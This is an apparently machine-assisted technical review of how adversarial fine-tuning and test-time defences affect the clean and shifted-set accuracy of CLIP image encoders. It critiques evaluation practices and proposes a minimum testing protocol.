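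Two models with equal ImageNet accuracy have the same expected accuracy on a shifted set, so any difference in their actual accuracy on that set is a difference in effective robustness. TeCoA-4 is within 0.6 points of the original CLIP on ImageNet but averages 21.0 points lower on the shifted sets, so almost all of that gap is a loss of effective robustness. TeCoA-2's effective robustness fell by more than its accuracy on the shifted sets did, because its higher ImageNet accuracy of 80.1% raises its expected accuracy on those sets.

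The fine-tuned encoders keep some of CLIP's advantage over ordinary classifiers. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers less accurate on ImageNet than a ResNet-50, which scores 76%, were close to chance on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A has 200 categories, so chance is 0.5%, and TeCoA-4's 19.8% is well above what its ImageNet accuracy would predict.

Adversarial fine-tuning gave the least protection against attacks where it lowered clean accuracy most. The table compares losses in clean accuracy relative to OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with robust accuracy at 4/255.

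| Test set | TeCoA-4, clean loss | TeCoA-4, robust | FARE-4, clean loss | FARE-4, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 5.7 points | 30.6% | 7.6 points | 23.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 51.0 points | 3.0% | 47.1 points | 2.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 13.4 points | 41.9% | 7.6 points | 40.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 5.4 points | 34.3% | 2.9 points | 30.9% |
| ObjectNet | 29.3 points | 13.1% | 25.0 points | 9.7% |

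On ImageNet-A, both encoders lost about 50 points of clean accuracy and gained at most 3 points of robust accuracy. Under the same attack, ΔCLIP's accuracy was 21.6% on ImageNet-A and 42.9% on ObjectNet.

### Ordinary fine-tuning as a control

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet without attacks also reduces its effective robustness. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned several CLIP encoders on clean ImageNet images and tested them on the same five sets. The table shows how many points each encoder's clean accuracy changed from its own starting model.

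| Test set | Ordinary, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | Ordinary, ViT-B/16 | TeCoA-2, ViT-L/14 | FARE-2, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.6 | +13.0 | +4.6 | −1.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | +6.3 | +9.0 | +0.7 | −2.5 |
| ImageNet-A | −12.3 | −13.1 | −38.3 | −30.2 |
| ImageNet-R | −9.2 | −12.0 | −7.7 | −2.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −3.0 | −1.9 | −1.2 | +0.1 |
| ObjectNet | −5.8 | −3.4 | −21.3 | −15.5 |
| Mean of the shifted sets | −4.8 | −4.3 | −13.6 | −10.1 |

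On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy at least as much as TeCoA-2 did, so forgetting could explain all of TeCoA-2's loss there. On the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, TeCoA-2 lost more than three times as much accuracy as the ordinarily fine-tuned ViT-L/14, so adversarial training probably caused most of that loss.

The control differs from TeCoA-2 because Wortsman and colleagues used larger input images, trained for ten epochs instead of two, and also updated the final classification layer. Ten epochs probably made the encoder forget more than two would have. On ImageNet-A, training the final layer alone lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, so most of the 12.3-point loss came from changing the encoder, which adversarial fine-tuning also changes.

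The learning rate is a larger source of uncertainty. When Wortsman and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 for ten epochs, a tenfold change in the learning rate altered ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points but accuracy under distribution shift by as much as 8 points. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore has no single effect on accuracy that could be subtracted from TeCoA-2's drop. A closer control would be to train the 224-pixel ViT-L/14 with TeCoA's loss function and settings but a perturbation budget of zero.

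Without attacks, FARE training would leave the encoder unchanged, so FARE-2's losses of 30.2 points on ImageNet-A and 15.5 on ObjectNet must come from training on attacked images. The narrow fine-tuning data could still contribute, as it may on satellite images.

Xing and colleagues compared clean and adversarial fine-tuning of the same small CLIP on TinyImageNet, and tested the results on datasets outside these five. Clean fine-tuning left accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged (84.9%, against 85.1% for the original), while TeCoA, the adversarial method, reduced it to 64.6%. On CIFAR-100, clean fine-tuning raised accuracy by 2.4 points and TeCoA lowered it by 21.2.

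### Pretraining data and resolution

ImageNet-A is also unusually sensitive to changes that have nothing to do with robustness. Wang and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-400M, and OpenAI's own 336-pixel version. The differences from OpenAI's standard ViT-L/14, in points, were:

| Test set | OpenCLIP, LAION-400M | OpenAI, 336 pixels | FARE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −2.7 | +1.1 | −1.0 |
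| ImageNet-V2 | −4.4 | +1.1 | −2.5 |
| ImageNet-A | −24.3 | +6.7 | −30.2 |
| ImageNet-R | −2.9 | +1.3 | −2.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.0 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| ObjectNet | −9.0 | +2.8 | −15.5 |

OpenCLIP scored 72.8% on ImageNet, not far below OpenAI's 75.5%, but only 46.5% on ImageNet-A. In all three columns, the largest change is on ImageNet-A and the next largest on ObjectNet. A modest weakening of the encoder, whatever its cause, may therefore produce a very large loss on ImageNet-A. Among ordinary classifiers more accurate than a ResNet-50, each additional point on ImageNet likewise brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

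Adversarial training may reduce accuracy most on ImageNet-A because its images require finer detail than those in the other sets, and the trained encoder responds less to faint detail. The gain from higher resolution suggests this, but it is conjecture, since the 336-pixel encoder also had extra training. One could test it by blurring the images slightly and checking whether the original CLIP then makes the same mistakes as FARE-2.

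Differences in pretraining data cannot explain the losses for TeCoA and FARE, because these encoders started from OpenAI's model. They matter much more for ΔCLIP, which is 24.7 points below OpenAI's standard encoder on ImageNet-A and 31.4 below the 336-pixel version, but only 0.4 below OpenCLIP. Wang and colleagues observe that OpenAI's private training data tends to give favourable results on this dataset. Most of ΔCLIP's apparent loss relative to OpenAI's encoders could therefore come from the difference in data. However, as on ImageNet, ΔCLIP's greater size and resolution may hide some loss from robust training.

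ΔCLIP beats OpenAI's standard encoder by 3.5 points on renditions and 8.7 points on sketches. Its size and data may explain this, but adversarial training can itself help with renditions. In tests by Taori and colleagues, one adversarially trained classifier with added noise-removing layers scored 5.7 points higher on ImageNet-R than its non-robust counterpart. Drawings and sculptures usually keep an object's outline but change its surface, so a classifier that relies less on fine texture might classify them more accurately.

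### Blur, noise and weather

Blur, noise, fog and compression are synthetic changes, but unlike an attack, they are not aimed at a particular model. The usual test is ImageNet-C, which applies such corruptions to ImageNet photographs at several levels of severity. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) reports the share of ImageNet accuracy that different models keep under natural shifts and under artificial ones, which include corruptions and computer-generated style changes. The last column gives approximate accuracies, calculated by multiplying these shares by ImageNet accuracy.

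| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Share kept, natural shifts | Share kept, artificial shifts | Accuracy, artificial shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.5% | 93.8% | 67.6% | 51% |
| ResNet-34, ordinary training | 73.3% | 42.3% | 47.1% | 35% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 44.3% | 38.8% | 64.7% | 29% |

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept a much larger share of its accuracy under artificial shifts than the ordinary ResNet-34, but it was less accurate on those images because its accuracy on the original images was so much lower. Under natural shifts, it kept a slightly smaller share than the ResNet-34. The two networks differ in size as well as training, so the comparison is only suggestive. CLIP already keeps about two thirds of its accuracy under artificial shifts, so adversarial training has less room to improve it.

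The average probably combines gains on some corruptions with losses on others. Taori and colleagues cite earlier evidence that robustness to attacks is correlated with robustness to Gaussian noise. Mild noise, like an attack, changes every pixel slightly and independently. Fog and reduced contrast change large areas together, often by far more than 4/255, so training on small perturbations is less likely to help. Comparing TeCoA and FARE with their starting encoder on each corruption separately would show whether CLIP follows this pattern.

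Robustness to attacks poorly predicts performance on new photographs. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 between effective robustness to attacks and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 among the classifiers with robustness training or extra data. For image corruptions, the correlation was 0.24.

Pretraining data can change corruption results too. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the failure rates of four non-robust CLIP L/14 models ranged from 13.2% to 25.8% on medium-severity corruptions, but only from 6.3% to 9.5% on ImageNet-R. A fair test of how adversarial training affects accuracy on corruptions therefore needs to compare the robust model with a non-robust one that had the same pretraining.

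### Restoring the lost accuracy

Weight interpolation can undo the accuracy loss that ordinary fine-tuning causes on shifted images. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of the original 336-pixel CLIP and its fine-tuned version in equal parts. The averaged model reached 79.9% on ImageNet-A, compared with 77.7% for the original and 65.4% for the fine-tuned model. It beat both models on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets.

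More generally, they found that accuracy along the path between the two models never fell below a straight line between their accuracies:

$$\text{acc}\big((1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta_1\big) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\text{acc}(\theta_0) + \alpha\,\text{acc}(\theta_1)$$

where θ₀ are the original weights, θ₁ the fine-tuned ones and α the share of the latter. If this also held for TeCoA-2, an equal mixture with the original CLIP would score at least 51.7% on ImageNet-A, 19 points more than TeCoA-2 alone.

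The mixture's robust accuracy is much harder to predict. After ordinary fine-tuning, the original and fine-tuned models have different strengths. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the final layer, the new model was more confident on ImageNet and the original was more confident on most shifted test sets. Under attack, the original CLIP contributes almost nothing, so mixing it back in may remove robustness faster than it restores clean accuracy. It would be useful to measure robust and clean accuracy across the full range of mixtures between the two models, on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet as well as ImageNet.

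Test-time defences avoid the problem by leaving the weights alone. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, discard the part of an image's embedding that lies outside the main directions of the category descriptions. They then match several crops of the image with several descriptions of each category. With a small CLIP, their method, COLA, gave these clean accuracies:

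| Model | ImageNet | V2 | A | R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.1% | 55.0% | 30.3% | 65.3% | 39.7% |
| Defence by Xing and colleagues | 51.7% | 49.3% | 29.6% | 61.4% | 35.1% |
| COLA | 62.8% | 55.4% | 31.8% | 65.7% | 39.4% |

COLA lost at most 0.3 points on any set. Zhu and colleagues also report 22.7% robust accuracy on ImageNet-A, but against a ten-step attack at only 1/255. Their figures for COLA's clean accuracy on ImageNet-A are inconsistent, with 37.3% instead of 31.8% in the comparison using a different attack, although the choice of attack cannot affect accuracy on clean images.

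## Re-testing with stronger attacks and better baselines

Published robust accuracies depend heavily on the attack, and clean-accuracy losses depend on how well the researchers trained each model. TGA-ZSR's robust accuracy was 9.6 points higher than PMG-AFT's under 100-step PGD, but only 0.1 points higher under AutoAttack. Three research groups that trained PMG-AFT on the same dataset at the same nominal budget found clean-accuracy losses of 4, 20 and 20 points.

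### Short PGD and AutoAttack

Wang and colleagues, who developed PMG-AFT, tested three models at 1/255 with ten-step PGD and then with AutoAttack. The means cover 16 datasets.

| Model | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 17.38% | 1.74% | 10% |
| TeCoA | 26.96% | 10.33% | 38% |
| PMG-AFT | 31.95% | 17.91% | 56% |

The order stays the same, and PMG-AFT's lead over TeCoA grows from 5.0 to 7.6 points, but each model's gain in robustness relative to its loss of clean accuracy changes. TeCoA lost 13.0 points of clean accuracy and kept only 10.33% accuracy under the stronger attack. On scene photographs, its robust accuracy fell from 19.21% to 0.21%.

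Yu and colleagues, who developed TGA-ZSR, compared 100-step PGD with AutoAttack, also at 1/255.

| Method | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 4.90% | 0.09% | −4.81 |
| TeCoA | 28.06% | 26.55% | −1.51 |
| FARE | 18.25% | 19.78% | +1.53 |
| PMG-AFT | 32.51% | 30.78% | −1.73 |
| TGA-ZSR | 42.09% | 30.86% | −11.23 |

Under PGD, TGA-ZSR had the highest accuracy on 15 of the 16 datasets. Under AutoAttack it led on seven.

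The AutoAttack figure for TGA-ZSR comes from a separate model with a much weaker clean-image penalty than the main model. Its clean accuracy is unpublished but probably lies between the 49.96% measured without the penalty and the main model's 56.44%, which would be 8.0 to 14.5 points below the original CLIP.

Oddly, FARE's accuracy rose under the stronger attack, AutoAttack, on 14 of the 16 datasets. If both tests used the same weights and images, PGD must have fooled the model on some images where AutoAttack failed. An image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, so FARE's mean accuracy would then be at most 18.1%, the average of the lower score on each dataset.

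### Why more steps do not always make a stronger attack

The original CLIP has almost no adversarial robustness, so its accuracy under an attack is a convenient gauge of the attack's strength. It kept 17.38% accuracy under Wang and colleagues' ten-step PGD at 1/255, but only 2.70% when Xing and colleagues used ten steps at the same budget on a similar selection of datasets. On CIFAR-10, the two figures were 42.18% and 0.74%. One possible cause of the difference is the update formula in Wang and colleagues' PMG-AFT paper, which uses the gradient instead of its sign. If the code did the same, small gradients would leave much of the budget unused, but the formula may be only a misprint.

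Step size also affects an attack's strength. Yu and colleagues used steps of 1/255 with a budget of 1/255, so one step moves a pixel from its original value to the edge of the permitted range. Even a hundred steps of that size cannot make fine adjustments, whereas AutoAttack can because it reduces its step size as it runs.

Similar accuracy under two attacks is weak evidence that either attack is close to the worst case. TGA-ZSR kept 40.50% accuracy under a third attack, CW, close to its result under PGD. But the version trained for *Finetune Like You Pretrain* did well under PGD and lost almost all of its accuracy under AutoAttack.

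Papers use the name "AutoAttack" for different tests. The PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR papers use the standard version, while Nie and colleagues use the name for its adaptive form of PGD alone, with 50 steps.

### Changing the test budget

A ranking at one perturbation budget may not hold at another. Yu and colleagues also averaged robust accuracy over attacks at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, using two-step PGD instead of 100-step. TGA-ZSR averaged 20.45% and PMG-AFT 19.27%, so TGA-ZSR's lead fell to 1.2 points. If the accuracies at 1/255 were about the same as under 100-step PGD, PMG-AFT must have been about 3 points ahead on average at the two larger budgets.

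The tradeoff also looks better when a clean-accuracy loss is reported beside robust accuracy at 1/255 than when the same loss is reported beside robust accuracy at 4/255.

### Image size, prompts and sample size

Preprocessing can change both clean and robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues enlarged every image to 224 by 224 pixels before the attack, while Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the CIFAR images at their original size. Xing and colleagues found that preprocessing significantly affected fine-tuned models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. FARE lost 10.7 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in their tests, compared with 0.5 in tests by Yu and colleagues. The two groups also used different learning rates, so preprocessing may explain only part of the gap.

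Prompt wording and category names affect the reference model as well as the robust one. The original CLIP's clean accuracies differ widely between these three papers:

| Dataset | Wang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalTech-101 | 32.42% | 85.34% | 85.66% |
| Flowers | 48.82% | 65.47% | 65.46% |
| Aircraft | 8.70% | 20.25% | 20.10% |
| EuroSAT | 50.84% | 42.59% | 42.59% |

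Different prompt wording around the category name is unlikely to lower accuracy on CalTech-101 by 53 points. A mismatch between the category names and the labels is a more plausible cause. Such an error would also hide losses by lowering the reference accuracy they are measured against. TeCoA's loss on CalTech-101 was 4.1 points in the first paper, 10.7 in the second and 14.0 in the third.

Small samples may explain some of the other differences. All the ten-step PGD accuracies in the PMG-AFT paper for CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Pets are multiples of 1/512, up to rounding. This suggests that the researchers tested only 512 images from each. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is

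$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 4.3 percentage points with 512 images, 3.1 with 1,000 and 1.0 with 10,000. Averaging 16 independent samples of 512 reduces it to about 1.1 points. Testing two models on the same images removes some of this noise from the difference between their scores, but a half-point lead on a few hundred images is still weak evidence that one model is better.

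### Robust accuracy above clean accuracy

Readers can detect some errors from the published tables alone. The unmodified image is one of the versions an attacker may choose, so on the same n images

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

where the bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct worst-case robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. For the same reason, it cannot rise when the budget grows.

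Nie and colleagues, whose test-time defence is called CSR, report 17.2% clean and 17.8% robust accuracy for a TeCoA ViT-B/32 on two scene datasets. The robust figure could be 0.6 points higher for innocent reasons. The two tests may have used different images, as Schlarmann and colleagues' tests did. An attack can also accidentally make the model correctly classify an image it had misclassified, and a program that scores only the attacked version will count that image as robust.

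More seriously, the attack had almost no effect. When Xing and colleagues ran ten-step PGD at the same budget on the same two datasets, TeCoA's mean accuracy fell from 20.7% to 10.6%. They fine-tuned TeCoA on TinyImageNet, whereas Nie and colleagues used ImageNet, but a better source dataset would not normally remove the whole effect of an attack. This adds to the suspicion that the attacks in the CSR paper did not target the fine-tuned weights, so its robust accuracies for those models are poor evidence.

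### Accuracy no better than chance

The second check compares each accuracy with that of a classifier that ignores the image. On PCAM, a tissue dataset with two categories, such a classifier scores about 50% with or without an attack. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, FARE-4 scored 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% under attack. This is no better than chance, but it added 3.9 points to FARE-4's mean robust accuracy over 13 datasets. The original CLIP was also near chance on clean images, but attacks could reverse its answers, so its robust accuracy on PCAM was near zero.

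Near-chance scores can also distort comparisons between robust models. In the 100-step PGD test by Yu and colleagues, PMG-AFT scored 48.64% on PCAM and FARE scored 10.17%. This difference accounts for 2.4 points of PMG-AFT's 14.3-point average lead over FARE, even though PMG-AFT's accuracy on PCAM was slightly below chance.

One remedy is to rescale each accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1:

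$$\text{adjusted accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

FARE-4's adjusted clean accuracy on PCAM is 0. On EuroSAT, where chance is about 10%, its 18.3% clean accuracy becomes roughly 9%.

### Means that include the source dataset

A third check removes the source dataset from the average. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, subtracting the ImageNet accuracy from the 16-dataset total gives these means for the original CLIP and TRAG:

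$$\frac{16\times 65.60-61.89}{15}\approx 65.8,\qquad \frac{16\times 59.60-71.16}{15}\approx 58.8$$

TRAG's clean-accuracy loss therefore increases from 6.0 to 7.0 points.

The same correction applies to the TGA-ZSR paper, whose averages include TinyImageNet, its source dataset. Removing TinyImageNet raises TGA-ZSR's accuracy loss from 8.0 to 9.7 points and TeCoA's from 18.6 to 20.3. FARE, which uses no labels, also improved on TinyImageNet, so its loss also rises, from 4.6 to 6.2 points.

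### A better-trained TeCoA

An old baseline can make a new method look better than it is. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA's ViT-B/32 at its original budget of 1/255. Clean accuracy rose from 54.6% with the original weights to 70.3% on ImageNet, and from 50.3% to 53.1% on average across the zero-shot datasets. This reduced TeCoA's zero-shot loss relative to the original CLIP from 13.8 to 11.0 points without any change to the method. FARE averaged 60.5% on the zero-shot datasets at the same budget, so retraining TeCoA cut FARE's lead from 10.2 to 7.4 points.

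Many later comparisons still use parts of the older recipe, which combined two-step PGD with ten epochs:

- Yu and colleagues and Xing and colleagues trained with two-step PGD on TinyImageNet.
- *Finetune Like You Pretrain* and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* also used two steps.
- Cui and colleagues kept TeCoA's ten epochs.
- Nie and colleagues ran each baseline with its original settings.
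- Wang and colleagues trained for ten epochs. Their paper mentions both two-step and ten-step PGD for training.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* and the ViT-L/14 comparison by Schlarmann and colleagues are exceptions. Training with a two-step attack may exaggerate the clean-accuracy loss, or it may produce a less robust model that keeps more of its clean accuracy. Distinguishing these cases requires a strong test attack.

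### The same methods in three laboratories

Three groups fine-tuned a small CLIP on TinyImageNet with adversarial perturbations of 1/255 and tested it on the same 15 other datasets. The table gives the mean loss in clean accuracy across those 15, in percentage points, relative to each group's own measurement of the original CLIP.

| Fine-tuning method | Wang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Xing and colleagues |
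|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 5.7 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| TeCoA | 13.4 | 20.3 | 21.9 |
| PMG-AFT | 3.9 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| FARE | – | 6.2 | 10.8 |

The first row suggests that Yu and colleagues' higher learning rate caused more forgetting. Their rate was twice that of the other two groups, and their model fine-tuned on clean images lost about twice as much accuracy.

Forgetting cannot explain why the other two groups disagree about PMG-AFT. They used the same learning rate, and their models fine-tuned on clean images lost almost the same amount of accuracy. Adversarial training added a much larger loss in the tests by Xing and colleagues, for both TeCoA and PMG-AFT. A weaker training attack in the PMG-AFT paper could explain this difference.

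AutoAttack results support that explanation. The developers' own PMG-AFT model lost 3.9 points of clean accuracy and kept 17.91% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the version by Yu and colleagues lost 19.7 points and kept 30.78%. TeCoA shows the same pattern, with AutoAttack accuracies of 10.33% and 26.55%. The comparison is approximate because the robust accuracies are averaged over 16 datasets instead of 15 and the CalTech-101 problem affects the first paper. It still suggests that the developers' PMG-AFT model lost little clean accuracy largely because it was less robust.

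### Defences that leave the weights unchanged

Test-time defences seem to avoid most of the tradeoff. CLIP keeps its original weights, and the defence modifies images before classification. TTC, the method of Xing and colleagues, starts from the observation that a small amount of random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one. It measures

$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

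where f is the image encoder and n is random noise. If τ is at least 0.2, TTC classifies the image with only the noise added. If τ is smaller, it changes the image over several steps to push its embedding away from the starting point.

On average over 16 datasets, TTC lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and reached 39.17% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255. Clean accuracy fell by 10.3 points on ImageNet but rose by 10.7 on EuroSAT, where random noise alone gave the same improvement. Without EuroSAT, the mean loss is about 2.6 points. For attacks at 4/255, the researchers increased the number of defence steps from two to five, which raised the mean loss to 5.5 points. A user who doesn't know the attacker's budget has to choose one setting, so they can't get both the smaller clean loss of two steps and the robustness of five steps to stronger attacks.

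CSR relies on the opposite kind of sensitivity. Nie and colleagues found that blurring away fine detail changes the embedding of an attacked image much more than that of a clean one. If the cosine similarity between the original and blurred embeddings is below 0.85, CSR adjusts the image in three steps, moving its embedding towards the blurred version and away from the original:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x_{\text{blur}})\big)-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)$$

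Images above the threshold pass through unchanged. Mean clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points with a ViT-B/16, and robust accuracy at 1/255 was 58.1%. CSR increased processing time on clean images from 3.4 to 4.2 milliseconds.

Nie and colleagues also re-tested TTC with several encoders, with much less favourable results:

| Tested by | Encoder | Attack | TTC's clean loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
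| Xing and colleagues | Small CLIP | Ten-step PGD, 1/255 | 1.8 points | 39.2% |
| Xing and colleagues | Small CLIP | Ten-step PGD, 4/255 | 5.5 points | 20.6% |
| Nie and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | Ten-step PGD, 1/255 | 3.3 points | 31.0% |
| Nie and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Ten-step PGD, 1/255 | 8.6 points | 24.5% |
| Nie and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 50-step PGD, 4/255 | 8.6 points | 8.5% |
| Nie and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | AutoAttack's PGD, 4/255 | 8.6 points | 0.3% |

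On ImageNet, TTC lowered the ViT-B/16's clean accuracy from 63.9% to 40.9%. This re-test comes from a group that developed a competing defence. They used TTC's original settings and may not have tuned them for the new encoder. The threshold of 0.2 may suit a smaller CLIP better. But Zhu and colleagues also measured a drop of about 10 points on ImageNet with a small CLIP, so two groups' implementations show a substantial loss on that dataset.

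### Attacks that account for the defence

An attack on CLIP alone does not test the system that a user of TTC or CSR actually runs. If D is the defence's change to the image, the relevant robust accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(D(x_i+\delta))=y_i\big]$$

An attack designed for f looks for a change that fools the undefended classifier. D may easily remove that change but miss another one within the same budget. For example, CSR does nothing to an image whose similarity stays above a threshold, so an attacker who knows this would try to keep the image above the threshold while fooling CLIP. A defence that uses random noise also needs repeated tests, because the same image may be classified correctly with one random draw and incorrectly with the next.

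In their main tests of TTC, Xing and colleagues assume that the attacker knows CLIP's weights but not the steps the defence takes at test time. They acknowledge that attacks designed for a particular test-time defence have bypassed such defences on conventional models, and their appendix discusses possible attacks on TTC.

Nie and colleagues tested CSR against more kinds of attack. On ImageNet at 4/255, its accuracy was 60.1% when AutoAttack was set to separate the image from its correct description, 45.0% when it was set to push the image toward a particular wrong category, and 47.6% when it used no labels. These attacks have different goals, but their objectives contain only CLIP's embeddings, so none of them accounts for CSR's blur or adjustment.

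CSR's own results suggest that re-testing with stronger attacks matters. With a ViT-B/16, CSR averaged 62.9% accuracy on clean images, 58.1% under ten-step PGD at 1/255 and 64.4% under 50-step PGD at 4/255. Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy or rise with the perturbation budget, so the 64.4% cannot be close to the worst case.

Nie and colleagues suggest that CSR exploits information in attacked images about the direction of the decision boundary. An ordinary attack uses the correct label to push an image away from its category, so pushing it back can reveal that category. This would explain why CSR did worse against attacks that aimed for a wrong category or used no labels. An attacker who knows about CSR has no reason to leave this information in the image.

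CSR's developers found that it is also vulnerable to an attack that alters the colours of the whole image, outside the usual limit on pixel changes. These alterations survive blurring, and CSR's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 3.7%, compared with 6.4% for TTC and 2.2% for the undefended CLIP.

TTC and CSR lose little clean accuracy, at least on the encoders their developers tested. Comparing these losses with those from adversarial fine-tuning requires robust accuracies measured by attacking the complete system. Until those measurements exist, such defences do not show that CLIP can become robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

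### A minimum protocol

The ViT-L/14 comparison by Schlarmann and colleagues already meets many of the requirements below, but it lacks a control fine-tuned on clean images and repeated training runs. A credible claim that a method preserves CLIP's clean accuracy should meet at least these conditions:

- **Reference model.** Report the robust model's loss relative to a non-robust CLIP with the same architecture and pretraining. For adversarial fine-tuning, include a model trained equally long on clean images.
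- **Fixed weights.** Choose one checkpoint and its settings before testing, then use it for every clean and robust result.
- **Matching test conditions.** Use the same images, image size, category names and prompts for all models. State how many images each test includes.
- **Attack strength.** Run AutoAttack, or at least its two versions of PGD with 100 steps each, against the final weights. Count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly before the attack and after every attempt. Test the original CLIP too, and investigate if its accuracy stays well above zero.
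- **Several budgets.** Report robust accuracy at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, so that a favourable choice of test budget cannot decide the ranking.
- **Individual datasets.** Publish every dataset's result, exclude the source dataset from the zero-shot mean, and mark datasets where accuracy is close to chance.
- **Tuned baselines.** Give older methods the same search over learning rates, training length and attack steps as the new one. Choose the settings on data outside the zero-shot test sets.
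- **Random variation.** Repeat training with at least three random seeds, and give a margin of error for the number of test images.
- **Test-time defences.** Attack the complete system, including any threshold, filter or random noise, and also report the result of an attack on CLIP alone. Use the same defence settings for clean and attacked images.

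## Comparison with supervised image classifiers

Supervised ImageNet classifiers lose about 8 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet when made robust to perturbations of 4/255. CLIP encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet for the same perturbation size lose less than 5 points on ImageNet but 12 to 19 points on other datasets. Part of that larger loss is the accuracy that classifiers ordinarily lose when made robust, and part comes from damage to abilities that fine-tuning on ImageNet does not exercise.

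### ImageNet classifiers and their non-robust counterparts

The closest pairs of standard and robust classifiers come from Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They trained seven networks, all Vision Transformers or ConvNeXts (a modern relative of the ResNet), on ImageNet without attacks, then continued training on ImageNet images attacked at 4/255. They tested both versions of each network on the same 5,000 images. The table gives group means, with robust accuracy measured under the full AutoAttack.

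| Networks | Parameters | Clean, non-robust | Clean, robust | Loss | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three small | 23 to 29 million | 79.8% | 71.8% | 8.0 points | 47.8% |
| Four larger | 40 to 89 million | 81.9% | 74.1% | 7.8 points | 52.0% |

The larger networks had only 50 epochs of adversarial training, compared with 300 for the small ones. With 250 epochs, the two largest reached 76.3% and 75.9% clean accuracy. The non-robust versions of the four larger networks all scored between 81.6% and 82.6%, so the two largest lost between 5.3 and 6.7 points.

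Like TeCoA and FARE, these models start from a fully trained non-robust network. But both phases of their training use ImageNet images, so the second phase can't erase anything learned from other data. The accuracy loss of roughly 8 points is therefore a good measure of the ordinary tradeoff between accuracy and robustness at this budget.

The training method matters a great deal. A small ConvNeXt trained from random weights on attacked images, for 50 epochs and with simple random cropping, reached 64.2% clean and 37.6% robust accuracy. Starting from a non-robust network, distorting and mixing the training images more heavily, and training for 300 epochs raised these figures to 72.7% and 49.5%. These changes roughly halved the loss in clean accuracy relative to a non-robust network and required no new images.

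Singh and colleagues also trained three of the robust networks for another 25 epochs at 8/255. Clean accuracy fell by a further 3.6 to 5.1 points, a smaller drop than the first 4/255 had caused. CLIP's accuracy loss under TeCoA also grows more slowly as the perturbation budget increases.

### The leading models

*RobustBench* introduced a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Its maintainers test with AutoAttack, which gave lower robust accuracies than almost all the original papers had reported. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 30 ImageNet models with non-robust models of the same architecture. The mean accuracy loss was 8.5 points and the median 7.7, close to the result of Singh and colleagues. Individual models ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4.

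Bunzel took the reference accuracies from published papers and model collections instead of retraining the networks. For one large collection, the references use the original training recipes rather than the improved ones released later. A robust model trained with modern methods may therefore be compared with a weak reference, which makes its accuracy loss look too small.

The leaderboard has no models newer than 2024 and omits AdvXL, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. The table combines the strongest published results at 4/255.

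| Model | Training images | Clean | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | DataComp-1B and ImageNet | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| AdvXL, ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B and ImageNet | 83.9% | 69.8% |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | ImageNet | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem | ImageNet | 75.9% | 56.1% |

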